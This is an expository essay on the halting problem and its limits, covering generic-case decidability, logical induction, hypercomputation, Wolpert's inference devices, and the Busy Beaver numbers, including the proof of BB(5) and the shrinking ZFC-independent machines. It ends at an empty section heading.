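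Hamkins and Miasnikov use machines with a tape that starts at a left edge and continues forever to the right. Each square holds a 0 or a 1, and the head starts at the edge. If the head moves left from there, it falls off and the run ends. They count this as not halting, because the machine hasn't reached its halting state.

A machine with n ordinary states has 2n rules, one for each combination of state and scanned symbol. Each rule specifies one of n + 1 next states (including the halting state), one of two symbols to write, and one of two directions to move, which gives 4(n + 1) possibilities per rule.

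The method runs the machine until one of three things happens:

- If the machine halts, the answer is "halts".
- If the head falls off, the answer is "does not halt".
- If the machine returns to a state it has already been in, the answer is "don't know".

This takes at most n steps. The third outcome is rare. If every rule is chosen at random, a machine entering a state for the first time is equally likely to move its head left or right. So as long as the machine keeps entering new states, the head moves as if a coin toss decided each step.

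Half of all machines fall off the tape on the first step, as Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues note in *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007). A theorem by George Pólya implies that a head moving left or right at random eventually falls off with probability 1. About 25% of these random walks are still on the tape after 10 moves, 8% after 100 and 0.8% after 10,000. A random machine with enough states will probably make 10,000 moves without repeating a state, so nearly all such machines fall off before repeating one.

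The share of machines for which the method gives an answer approaches 100% slowly. With 100 states, a random machine typically returns to a state it has already been in after about a dozen moves, and the method gives no answer for about a quarter of the machines.

The theorem also has little bearing on the programs people care about. The method almost always outputs "does not halt" because the head falls off the tape before the machine does anything interesting. A machine designed to search for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture would not fall off, so the method would output "don't know" as soon as a state repeated.

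The proof doesn't work if the tape is infinite in both directions, because there is no edge. Hamkins and Miasnikov left that case open, and Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen still described it as open in *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015). On either kind of tape, about 13.5% of large machines are easy because none of their rules leads to the halting state. Each rule avoids that state with probability n/(n + 1), so all 2n rules avoid it with probability approaching 1/e² as n grows.

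The Post correspondence problem is also undecidable but easy in most cases. The task is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, makes joining the first words spell the same text as joining the second words. For the pairs (ab, a) and (c, bc), the answer is yes, since taking them in that order spells "abc" both ways.

Any solution must start with a pair in which one word begins with the other. Gilman and colleagues use a program that outputs "no" if there is no such pair and otherwise gives no answer. Given 20 random pairs of words, each up to 20 letters long and written in a two-letter alphabet, it fails to answer in at most about 0.04% of cases.

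### Languages in which hard cases stay common

Whether most cases are easy depends on the programming language. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++. A SpaciousC++ program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its text is spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Every C++ program has an equivalent in this language, but nearly all texts lack the spaces and so halt at once. Valmari calls this kind of effect "an anomaly stealing the result", and he regards the machines that fall off the tape as another example.

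In other languages a fixed share of cases stays hard. Suppose a language ignores any text after the end of a program. If texts consist of bits and a program is 100 bits long, at least one in 2¹⁰⁰ texts of any greater length behaves exactly like that program.

Suppose a tester T is never wrong about whether a program halts on its own text, but may output "don't know". By the halting proof, T cannot answer correctly about a program that runs T on its input and then does the opposite of what T predicts. The same is true of that program's copies, which make up a fixed share of all long texts, possibly tiny but above zero.

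The result for the same language is different if the question is instead whether a program halts on an empty input. Most long texts are short programs followed by ignored text, so a tester with a table of answers for short programs can handle most of them. Valmari shows that for any failure rate above zero, some tester of this kind fails no more often than that. But no program can construct the correct table for every length. He could not determine whether C++ has enough copies of each program for the first argument to apply.

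Bienvenu and colleagues prove a more general result for *optimal* machines, on which the shortest program for producing any text is at most a fixed number of bits longer than on any other machine. For these machines, there is a single positive error rate such that every algorithm for halting, including those that flip coins, reaches it or comes arbitrarily close at infinitely many program lengths.

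The proof uses the number H of programs of up to n bits that halt. If we knew H, we could run all programs of up to n bits until H of them had halted, and know that the rest never will. We could then find a text that none of them prints. If H had a description much shorter than n bits, a program of fewer than n bits could use it to print that text, which is a contradiction.

An algorithm with very few errors would provide such a description. Counting its "halts" answers would give almost exactly H, and a correction would supply the rest. If the algorithm were wrong on one program in a million, for instance, the correction would take about n − 20 bits. The description also has to include the algorithm, so this argument alone doesn't rule out longer algorithms making fewer errors. But at infinitely many lengths n, the number n itself can encode the algorithm, so the same limit applies to every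 algorithm.

Calude and Desfontaines (2015), in *Universality and Almost Decidability*, confirm that some universal machines have a halting problem that a program can decide for almost all inputs, and others do not.

### Waiting, then guessing

One might also run a program for a long time and then guess that it will never halt. Calude and Stay offer two results to support this. In the first, they assume that running times follow a probability distribution that a program can compute. For any chosen level, however small, they can then compute a time after which the probability that a program will still halt is below that level.

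Valmari objects that this is true simply because the assumed distribution gives long running times a low probability. Actual running times cannot follow such a distribution for every program length. There are 2ᴺ programs of N bits, so if fewer than one in 2ᴺ of them halts after a certain time, none does. If we could compute that time for every N, we could decide whether any given program halts.

The second result doesn't need this assumption. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, then "the number of steps this program takes" describes t in only slightly more than N bits. Few numbers with more than about 2N bits have such short descriptions, so late halting times are rare among all numbers, and a program is unlikely to halt at a late moment chosen at random. But this is true even of a program that is certain to halt, because it halts at only one moment. The result therefore doesn't make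 it likely that a program still running will never halt.

The waiting times are also impossibly long in practice. Calude and Stay report that a program searching for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long on one natural universal machine. Their threshold grows exponentially with program length and exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps for this program. Someone could build a universal machine on which the search is a one-bit program with a very short threshold, but that would provide no new evidence about the conjecture.

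### Answering with probabilities

Mathematicians often have more confidence in one unproved conjecture than in another, but ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so we would have to be as sure of the digit as we are of the sum.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a partial solution. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, they designed an algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and revises it each day. They describe the probabilities as prices in a market with the following parts:

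- **Proofs.** A slow process publishes theorems. For instance, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic whose proof has at most n characters.
- **Prices.** A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 70 cents therefore represents a probability of 70%.
- **Traders.** A trader is a program that sees the prices up to day n and decides what to buy and sell. Its computing time may grow with n, but only polynomially.

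A trader *exploits* the market if, given the published theorems, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share every day, and once the proof was published it would gain 50 cents on each share. A *logical inductor* is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market. Their algorithm simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined orders can gain almost nothing. It can always find such prices because the rules require orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader can't switch suddenly from buying to selling when a price reaches 50 cents, so at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, it does neither.

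The price of every statement converges to $1 if the theory proves it, $0 if the theory refutes it, and a value strictly in between if the theory cannot settle it. Prices can also become accurate long before a proof appears. In a 2017 summary, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "outpace their underlying deductive process".

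For halting, they prove three results about lists of programs that a fast procedure can write out:

- If every program on the list halts, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The programs may take far longer to run than anyone could wait. For instance, program n could count to a number with 10ⁿ digits and then stop.
- If the theory can prove that each program on the list never halts, this price approaches $0.
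- If the programs never halt but the theory can't prove it, the price of "program n halts within f(n) steps" on day n still approaches $0, for any function f that a program can compute.

The third result applies to E, the program from the short proof of Gödel's theorem. E never halts on its own text, but the theory can't prove this, so the price of "E halts on its own text" never falls to zero. A logical inductor does learn not to expect E to halt within any number of steps that a program can name in advance.

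Diagonal programs don't defeat the market either. For each day n, one can write a program that computes that day's price of the statement "this program halts", then halts if the price is below 50 cents and otherwise loops forever. A price near $1 or $0 would therefore be wrong. As n grows, the price on day n approaches 50 cents, and no trader can predict which side of 50 cents it will fall on. There is no contradiction because the price gives almost no information about whether the program halts.

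All these guarantees concern what happens eventually. The prices on any finite number of days could be absurd without allowing a trader to make unlimited gains. Nor can any program compute, for every statement, when its price becomes reliable:

1. Suppose a program could compute, for each statement, a day from which the price always stays within 10 cents of its final value.
2. Write a program D that finds this day for the statement "D prints yes" and computes that day's price. If the price is above 50 cents, D prints "no". Otherwise it prints "yes".
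3. D always finishes, so the theory can prove what it prints. The final price of "D prints yes" is therefore $1 or $0.
4. If D prints "no", the final price is $0, so the price on that day was at most 10 cents and D should have printed "yes". If D prints "yes", the final price is $1, so the price was at least 90 cents and D should have printed "no".

Logical induction therefore does not conflict with Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem that a system must sometimes abstain if it always finishes and its probabilities are always nearly right. A logical inductor always gives a probability, but that probability is not guaranteed to be nearly right for a particular statement on a particular day.

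Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on, and their bounds on how fast the prices converge are poor.

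## Finite computers, stronger computers and machines inside the world they predict

Trial-and-error machines and logical inductors are still Turing machines. They don't violate the halting theorem because they aren't guaranteed to give a correct and final answer. Existing computers, however, are weaker than Turing machines because their memory is finite, and some philosophers think that computers stronger than Turing machines may be possible.

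### Computers with finite memory

A computer whose changeable contents, including its place in the program, take up m bits has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If nothing reaches it from outside while it runs, then after 2ᵐ steps it has either halted or repeated a state, and if it has repeated a state it will loop forever. A larger computer can therefore decide whether it halts by simulating 2ᵐ steps. So halting is decidable for every computer that anyone has built.

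The halting problem for finite computers is decidable only in principle. A memory of 1,000 bits is too small to hold a full-length text message, but it has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. A computer running since the Big Bang at 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers, would have taken fewer than 10³⁶ steps. For a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the number of possible states has about 41 billion digits.

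The diagonal argument also has a finite version. Suppose a predictor H is right about every program that fits in m bits, and let D be the program that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If D fitted in m bits, H would be wrong about it. So D must be longer than m bits, and since D is only H with a few extra lines, H must be at least roughly as large as the largest programs it predicts.

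Finite memory changes so little mainly because mathematicians ask about programs with no memory limit. A search for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture has to store the current even number, one of its two parts, the number it is testing for primality and a possible divisor. If these four numbers share 1,000 bits equally, none can be larger than about 10⁷⁵. Past that limit, the computer crashes or goes back to small numbers. Deciding whether it halts would tell us at most whether there is an exception below 10⁷⁵, but the conjecture is about whether the search would ever find one if we kept adding memory.

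A computer with finite memory can't be omniscient either. With 1,000 bits of memory, for example, it can't store most questions, let alone answer them.

### Turing's oracle

Turing described a stronger kind of machine in his 1939 paper on ordinal logics. He added an *oracle* to an ordinary machine, a device that answers a class of questions no program can decide. He did not explain how the oracle might work, saying only that it "cannot be a machine". Jack Copeland notes in *Accelerating Turing Machines* (2002) that Turing's own oracle answered questions of the same form as the twin prime conjecture. Later writers usually start with an oracle for halting, which would settle Goldbach's conjecture with a single question.

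Such an oracle still has a limit. Let O be a device that correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever" for any ordinary program and input, and call a program that can consult O an O-program.

No O-program H can correctly determine, for every O-program and input, whether the program halts on that input. The diagonal proof still works, because a program that calls H and does the opposite of H's answer is itself an O-program, and H would be wrong about whether that program halts when given its own text.

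The proof works for any oracle because it doesn't depend on which questions O answers. It doesn't show that O itself is impossible. Copeland considers a program that consults O directly about (p, p) and then does the opposite of O's answer. When this program runs on its own text, O receives a text that is not an ordinary program. On Copeland's convention, O gives the same output for such texts as for programs that never halt, so the program halts. This output is not an error, because O's task covers only ordinary programs.

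A second oracle, O₂, could answer halting questions about O-programs. For example, an O-program could go through the numbers N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, use O to check whether a search for twin primes above N ever halts, and stop at the first N for which it doesn't. This program halts exactly if the twin prime conjecture is false, so O₂ would settle the conjecture. But programs that use O₂ cannot solve their own halting problem, which would take a third oracle, and so on without end.

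### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Copeland proposes one way an oracle might work. It would be a Turing machine that takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so that it performs infinitely many steps before two moments have passed. Bertrand Russell described this pattern in a 1914 lecture. Copeland's machine would simulate any given program and sound a hooter if that program halts. If two moments pass in silence, the program never halts.

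Instead of sounding a hooter, the machine can write a 0 on a particular square and change it to a 1 if the simulated program halts. This is how the trial-and-error machine works, except that we can now look at the square after the last possible change. Copeland argues that this doesn't contradict the halting theorem, because the theorem concerns machines that stop to signal that their answer is final, while this one depends on an outside clock.

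In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson argued that such machines are contradictory. He imagined someone switching a lamp on and off infinitely often within two minutes. Afterwards the lamp must be on or off, but the person never switched it on without switching it off again, or off without switching it on again. Paul Benacerraf replied that the instructions cover only the time before the two minutes are up, so they don't determine whether the lamp is on or off afterwards. Thomson later called his argument "worthless".

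The lamp does show why speeding up a machine isn't enough to answer harder questions. If the twin prime conjecture is true, a trial-and-error machine that tests it never stops changing its answer. Potgieter (2011) points out in *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* that if this machine accelerated, the square holding its answer would, like the lamp, have no definite final value.

Potgieter also proves that no accelerating machine can solve the halting problem for accelerating machines, where "halting" means that the output settles. His proof covers any class of machines that satisfies two conditions. Each machine must have a description that other machines in the class can take as input. And for every machine that always outputs 0 or 1, there must be another that outputs 0 whenever the first does and otherwise gives no output. An accelerating machine can avoid giving an output by flipping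 a square forever. Potgieter reports a reply by Toby Ord and Tien Kieu, who accept the proof but point out that a proposed device may not belong to such a class, or may be useful without solving its own halting problem.

The physical obstacle is more serious. If the squares of the tape are one centimetre wide, the first step takes a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the machine's head has to move faster than light from the 36th step onwards.

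### Computers near black holes

General relativity seems to offer a way around this, because clocks in different places can run at different rates. The computer runs at an ordinary speed while the observer's clock runs slow. *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014) explains that the theory sets no limit on the strength of a gravitational field, and therefore no limit on how much the two rates can differ.

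In a *Malament-Hogarth spacetime* the difference is infinite. The computer runs forever by its own clock, but the observer needs only a finite time to reach an event that has the whole run in its past. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) describes a computer that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and sends a signal if it finds one. If the observer receives a signal before this event, they know that ZFC is inconsistent. If they receive none, they can conclude that ZFC is consistent, as long as the computer never broke down.

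In one version, the computer stays outside a rotating, electrically charged black hole while the observer falls in, so the observer can never report the answer to anyone outside. The computer would also need unlimited energy and memory. In all such spacetimes, the state of the universe at one moment doesn't determine everything that happens later. Penrose conjectured that, apart from exceptional cases, such failures of determinism don't occur in nature.

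### Copeland and Davis on hypercomputation

Copeland named the study of such machines *hypercomputation*. His case for taking it seriously starts from the fact that the Church-Turing thesis is about a person who follows rules with pencil and paper. In *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, Copeland and Proudfoot (2000) call it a "myth" that Turing proved stronger machines impossible. They argue that researchers should look for physical, chemical or biological processes that could act as an oracle, because a universal Turing machine can reach only a tiny part of mathematics. They call finding such a process "a big if".

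To exclude such machines, one needs a different claim, the *physical Church-Turing thesis*, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical device can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some claims now named after Church and Turing as "at best very distant relatives" of the original. The logician Robin Gandy proposed a narrower version that covers only machines that work on finite data with a finite program. Potgieter finds Gandy's version reasonable but thinks the physical thesis is false if the result of any physical process counts as computed. For example, if someone tossed a coin forever, the probability that some program prints the same sequence of results would be zero, because there are far more infinite sequences than programs.

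But the coin is no use as an oracle, because its results don't answer any question. Martin Davis makes a related criticism of Hava Siegelmann's work on neural networks whose weights can be any real numbers, with infinitely many digits, which lets them compute things that no Turing machine can. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, Davis objects that the weights are in effect inputs, so that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". For example, the nth binary digit of a weight could be 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A network could then read the solution to the halting problem from this weight, but whoever set the weight would have needed the solution already. In practice, networks store only a fixed number of digits for each weight.

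Davis (2004) gives two further arguments in a mailing-list posting, *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*. The first is that Turing's model covers every device that could be built under the laws of physics as we now understand them. He argues that it would take an "astounding" discovery to change this, so the burden of proof is on those who disagree. His example of such a discovery is a black hole with the properties described above.

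The second is that we will only ever see finitely many of a machine's outputs, so we could hardly be sure that it is a hypercomputer. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis imagines engineers unveiling a machine that prints an uncomputable sequence of numbers. However long the audience watches, the numbers printed so far also begin infinitely many computable sequences. Ord holds that this doesn't make such machines any less possible. Davis agrees, but says it counts against their usefulness.

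Davis's first argument is the stronger one. Finitely many observations can't prove that a device solves the halting problem, but they can't prove a law of physics either, and we still rely on such laws. If a device had correctly predicted the halting of thousands of programs, and a well-tested theory explained how it worked, we would have good reason to trust it when it output "runs forever". Nobody has such a theory, but Davis doesn't claim that nobody ever will. He had already written in 1958 that we can't rule out that someone will one day present us with an oracle.

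### Wolpert's inference devices

A computer is part of the world, and this limits what it can predict about the world. In the early 1800s Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows the position and velocity of every particle and calculates the entire future. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), David Wolpert proves that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts.

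Wolpert starts with every history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A history includes everything that ever happens, so it determines how a device is set up and whether it finally answers "yes" or "no". The device can *infer* the answer to a question if, for some setup, it answers correctly in every history with that setup. The setup may include any amount of information and any program.

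No device can correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?", because both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. The question becomes less artificial if someone connects the computer to a lamp that lights at noon if and only if the screen shows "no" at 11:59. The computer then can't correctly answer, at 11:59, whether the lamp will be lit at noon.

The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose that the universe is deterministic and that different states never develop into the same state. Let H be the set of states that develop, over a year, from the states at noon in which the device's display shows "yes". The question is whether the universe will be outside H a year after noon. If the display shows "yes" at noon, the universe will be inside H, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside. The display is therefore wrong either way, even if the programmer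 has put the correct answer into the program.

The proof assumes that the device is part of the universe, that both of its answers are possible, and that "infer" means to give a guaranteed correct answer. It doesn't assume particular laws of physics or limit computing power, so it also applies to a device with a halting oracle. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that the results would hold even if signals could travel faster than light. They also hold for observation and memory, since a device can fail in the same way on a question about the past.

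As with the halting theorem, each device has its own question that it cannot answer correctly, but Wolpert proves that for any single question, some possible device can infer the answer. A second computer, not connected to the lamp, could predict the lamp's state by working out what the first computer will show. Wolpert also defines a stronger kind of device, analogous to a universal Turing machine, and proves that no universe can contain more than one.

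Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who finds it "pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. Aaronson doubts that Laplace would have disagreed, though he thinks it can be useful to spell out the assumptions. The central step is simple, but the theorem rules out any machine, however powerful, that can answer every question about its own universe.

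Turing's theorem requires an infinite class of questions and doesn't apply to computers with a fixed amount of memory, whereas Wolpert's applies even to a device with a single bit. But Wolpert's theorem covers only questions whose answers differ between possible histories. Goldbach's conjecture is either true in all of them or false in all of them, so the theorem doesn't limit what a device could find out about it or any other question in pure mathematics.

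## How soon undecidability appears: evidence from small Turing machines

Every sound theory leaves some halting question unsettled, but the theorems don't show how complicated a program has to be before this happens. The limit would hardly matter to working mathematicians if the simplest such program were enormous, but they may already have run into it if the program is only a few lines long. One way to find out is to go through Turing machines in order of their number of states and see at what size we can no longer prove whether every machine halts.

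### The Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined what we now call the *Busy Beaver numbers*. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine with two symbols, 0 and 1, takes before it stops, if it starts on a tape of 0s. The 0 serves as the blank. There is a largest number because there are only finitely many n-state machines. For two states there are 6,561 possible tables of rules, and this one holds the record:

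| State | On a 0 | On a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, stop |

One two-state Turing machine, started on a blank tape, writes four 1s and stops at its sixth step. Every other two-state machine either stops by then or runs forever, so BB(2) = 6.

Anyone who knows BB(n), or any larger number, can decide whether an n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for that many steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. A program that computed such a number for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, even for machines with an input, because a few extra states can write the input on the tape first. So no such program exists, and no computable function stays above BB(n) from some point on.

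Each single BB(n) is still just a number, and some program prints it. What we can ask is whether anyone can prove which number it is. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) lists all the values that people have established:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB(n) | 1 | 6 | 21 | 107 | 47,176,870 |

### How BB(5) fell

Predictions in this field have often been wrong. Radó wrote in 1963 that the case of four states seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady later solved it, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value for five. By then Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is the record, one must show that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops.

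*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) did this. The proof grew out of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online project that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors have no academic post, and some are anonymous. One of them, known only as mxdys, completed the proof in the spring of 2024 in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. According to the July issue of *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter on this research, Marcelo Fornet used Anthropic's AI model Claude that month to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the last two machines followed within two weeks.

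There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but most differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts with an empty table and runs it until the machine needs a missing rule. It then tries every way of filling that gap, and carries on. If a machine never needs its missing rules, one proof covers every way of filling them in. This leaves 181,385,789 machines:

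| How the proof settles the machine | Machines |
|---|---|
| It runs the machine until it stops | 48,379,894 |
| It finds a repeating cycle of steps | 126,994,099 |
| It finds a closed set of situations | 6,011,759 |
| It reduces the machine to one already settled | 24 |
| It has a separate proof for that machine | 13 |

Blanchard and colleagues call the programs that do most of this work *deciders*. Each decider always finishes but may output "unknown".

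Some machines loop forever because they return to an earlier configuration, with the same state, tape contents and head position. Far more repeat the same steps a few squares further along the tape. Turing's first example, which prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, goes through the same four rules every four steps, but it never returns to an earlier configuration because its tape keeps filling up.

To detect this, the decider records the state and the scanned symbol at each step and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. Suppose the head is further right than it has ever been each time the sequence begins. The tape ahead is then blank both times. In the next round, the head only goes back to squares it has just visited, where it left the same symbols as in the round before. So the next round and every later one must go the same way.

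**Closed sets.** Some machines never settle into a cycle, such as this one:

| State | On a 0 | On a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | move right, stay in A |
| B | move left, go to C | stop |
| C | write 1, move right, go to A | move left, stay in C |

It sweeps back and forth over a growing block of 1s and adds another 1 at each end. Every sweep is longer than the last. The machine would stop if it ever scanned a 1 in state B, so we need to show that it never does. Consider the set that contains the starting situation and every situation in which the 1s form one unbroken block and the head is in one of these places:

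- in state A, on the block or on the 0 just after it
- in state B, on the 0 just after the block
- in state C, on the block or on the 0 just before it

Each rule leads from one situation in this set to another in the set. For example, when the machine is in state A on the 0 after the block, it lengthens the block by one and moves to the next 0 in state B. The machine starts inside the set and can't leave it, and state B never scans a 1 in any of the set's situations, so the machine never stops. The set also includes situations that the machine never reaches, but they don't affect the proof. Deciders search for such sets automatically, and the most productive one describes them by the short strings of symbols that can occur on the tape.

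Neither method was enough for the last 13 machines. One of them, Skelet #1, falls into a cycle, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have discovered this by running it. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

### Why BB(6) is stuck

In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps before stopping. The double arrow stands for a tower of exponents, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. In the bound, the value of a tower of eight 10s gives the number of 10s in a second tower, and the value of the second gives the number of 10s in a third. The value of the third tower is the bound.

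Despite the size of this number, researchers can prove that such a machine stops by using rules that skip vast numbers of steps at once. The search is held up by machines that keep running and that nobody can prove will never stop. At the start of July 2026, 1,094 of about 33 billion six-state machines were undecided. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reported 999 at the end of August. A month later 797 were left, a drop that the September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes largely to AI systems, and by 30 October there were 608.

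At that rate the list could soon be short, but it probably won't be empty, because deciding whether some of its machines halt would mean solving hard problems in number theory.

### Antihydra

The best-known of these machines is Antihydra, which mxdys noticed in June 2024. A contributor called Racheline soon worked out what it does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a version that anyone can follow with pencil and paper. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0, and repeat these steps:

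1. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1.
2. If the counter has reached −1, stop.
3. Add half of the number to itself, ignoring any remainder.

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

Antihydra stops if and only if this procedure does. For that to happen, odd numbers would at some point have to outnumber even ones by more than two to one, which nobody expects. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the counter would rise by half a point per round on average. It has in fact passed 2³⁷, about 137 billion, after 2³⁸ rounds.

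The same assumption gives the chance that the counter ever falls from 2³⁷ to −1. Let r be the chance that it ever drops one point below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by two and then has to drop by one point three times. So r = ½ + ½r³, and the solution that applies here is about 0.618. To reach −1, the counter would have to make more than 137 billion such drops, and the chance of that is less than one in 10 to the power 28 billion.

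This is excellent evidence but not a proof, because the numbers aren't random. Each one is determined by the one before it, and nobody knows how to prove that odd and even numbers appear even roughly equally often. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a similar rule: halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove it, without success.

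Busy Beaver researchers call machines like Antihydra *Cryptids*. Some others probably do stop, and Blanchard and colleagues mention one that has a two-in-five chance of stopping by a similar calculation. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, describe an AI system at Google DeepMind that may have found eleven more. It runs a machine, looks for patterns on the tape, guesses the arithmetical rule behind them and proves in Lean that the machine follows this rule, but it does not settle whether the machine stops. Some of the eleven may not qualify as Cryptids, because the community reserves the name for machines whose arithmetical problem is considered hard, while Dos Santos and colleagues include any whose problem is still open.

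So a question that seems out of reach appears with only six states and eleven working rules, though its difficulty does not show that it is unprovable. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer every question of a certain Collatz-like kind, but his result does not establish whether any particular one can be answered. Dos Santos and colleagues call the idea that six-state Cryptids lie near the limits of ZFC speculative. As with any halting question, a proof that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra halts would show that it never does.

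Blanchard and colleagues predict, "in perpetuating a long standing tradition", that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). Brady's earlier prediction about five-state machines turned out to be wrong.

### Every theory runs out of Busy Beaver numbers

If ZFC is consistent, then for some number of states there is a machine for which ZFC cannot prove either that it halts or that it runs forever. The proof works for any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic and has axioms a program can list.

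1. Build a machine M that goes through T's theorems and stops if it finds a contradiction. Let k be its number of states. Since T is consistent, M never stops.
2. Suppose T proves that BB(k) is b, for some particular number b.
3. T can also follow M's run for b steps and prove that M has not stopped by then.
4. So T proves that M never stops, which amounts to proving that T is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, T can't do that. So T proves no value for BB(k).

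The same argument covers every larger number of states, because adding unused states to M doesn't change what it does. T can therefore prove at most the values of BB(1) to BB(k − 1), and it cannot prove even an upper limit on BB(k).

How large is k for ZFC? BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* keeps a list of the smallest known machines that ZFC, if it is sound, cannot settle:

| Date | States | Found by |
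|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 1,919, then 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| July and August 2024 | 643, then 636 | Rohan Ridenour |
| July 2025 | 588, then 549 | Andrew J. Wade |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
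| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

In early September 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) proposed on the social network Mathstodon that AI companies spend heavily on shrinking this machine, and gave the record as 549 states. The record was already 432, and within seven weeks it had halved. Researchers used Claude to produce computer-checked proofs that the 254-state and 215-state machines do what their builders intended.

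Part of the progress came from better compilers, which turn a readable description into a table of rules. Another part came from choosing which theory to search. The machine can go through the theorems of any theory that is consistent exactly when ZFC is, so Wade could leave out the axiom of regularity. The table of the 215-state machine would fit into about 525 bytes, the length of a short paragraph.

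So ZFC can determine at least the first five Busy Beaver numbers and at most the first 214. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot determine BB(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine BB(10). His later *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* prompted discussion of whether ZFC might fail as early as BB(7), BB(8) or BB(9).

The figure of 215 is limited evidence that unanswerable questions are close at hand, because anyone who trusts ZFC will accept that this machine never stops. The record measures how little space it takes to write down a theory and a proof checker. It would be much more troubling if ZFC couldn't settle whether a machine like Antihydra halts, because nobody has an axiom to suggest that would help.

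### A machine for New Foundations

New Foundations is a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. Unlike ZFC, it has a set of all sets, and for decades nobody knew whether it was consistent. *Some context for the recent proof* (Holmes, 2026) describes the background to the consistency proof that Randall Holmes completed with Sky Wilshaw, who verified it in Lean.

On 16 November 2026 a contributor with the username svennik-alt-account used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that stops if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. According to the wiki entry quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the method depended on a new theorem that New Foundations can be reconstructed inside one of its variants. This variant allows objects that are not sets and adds an axiom that there is an infinite set. GPT-6 Astra came up with the informal argument, and Claude Fable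 5.2 turned it into Lean code.

We know from Holmes and Wilshaw that the 192-state machine never halts. ZFC can prove this, though New Foundations cannot, so the machine doesn't break the 215-state record for machines that ZFC cannot settle.

### Famous conjectures as small machines

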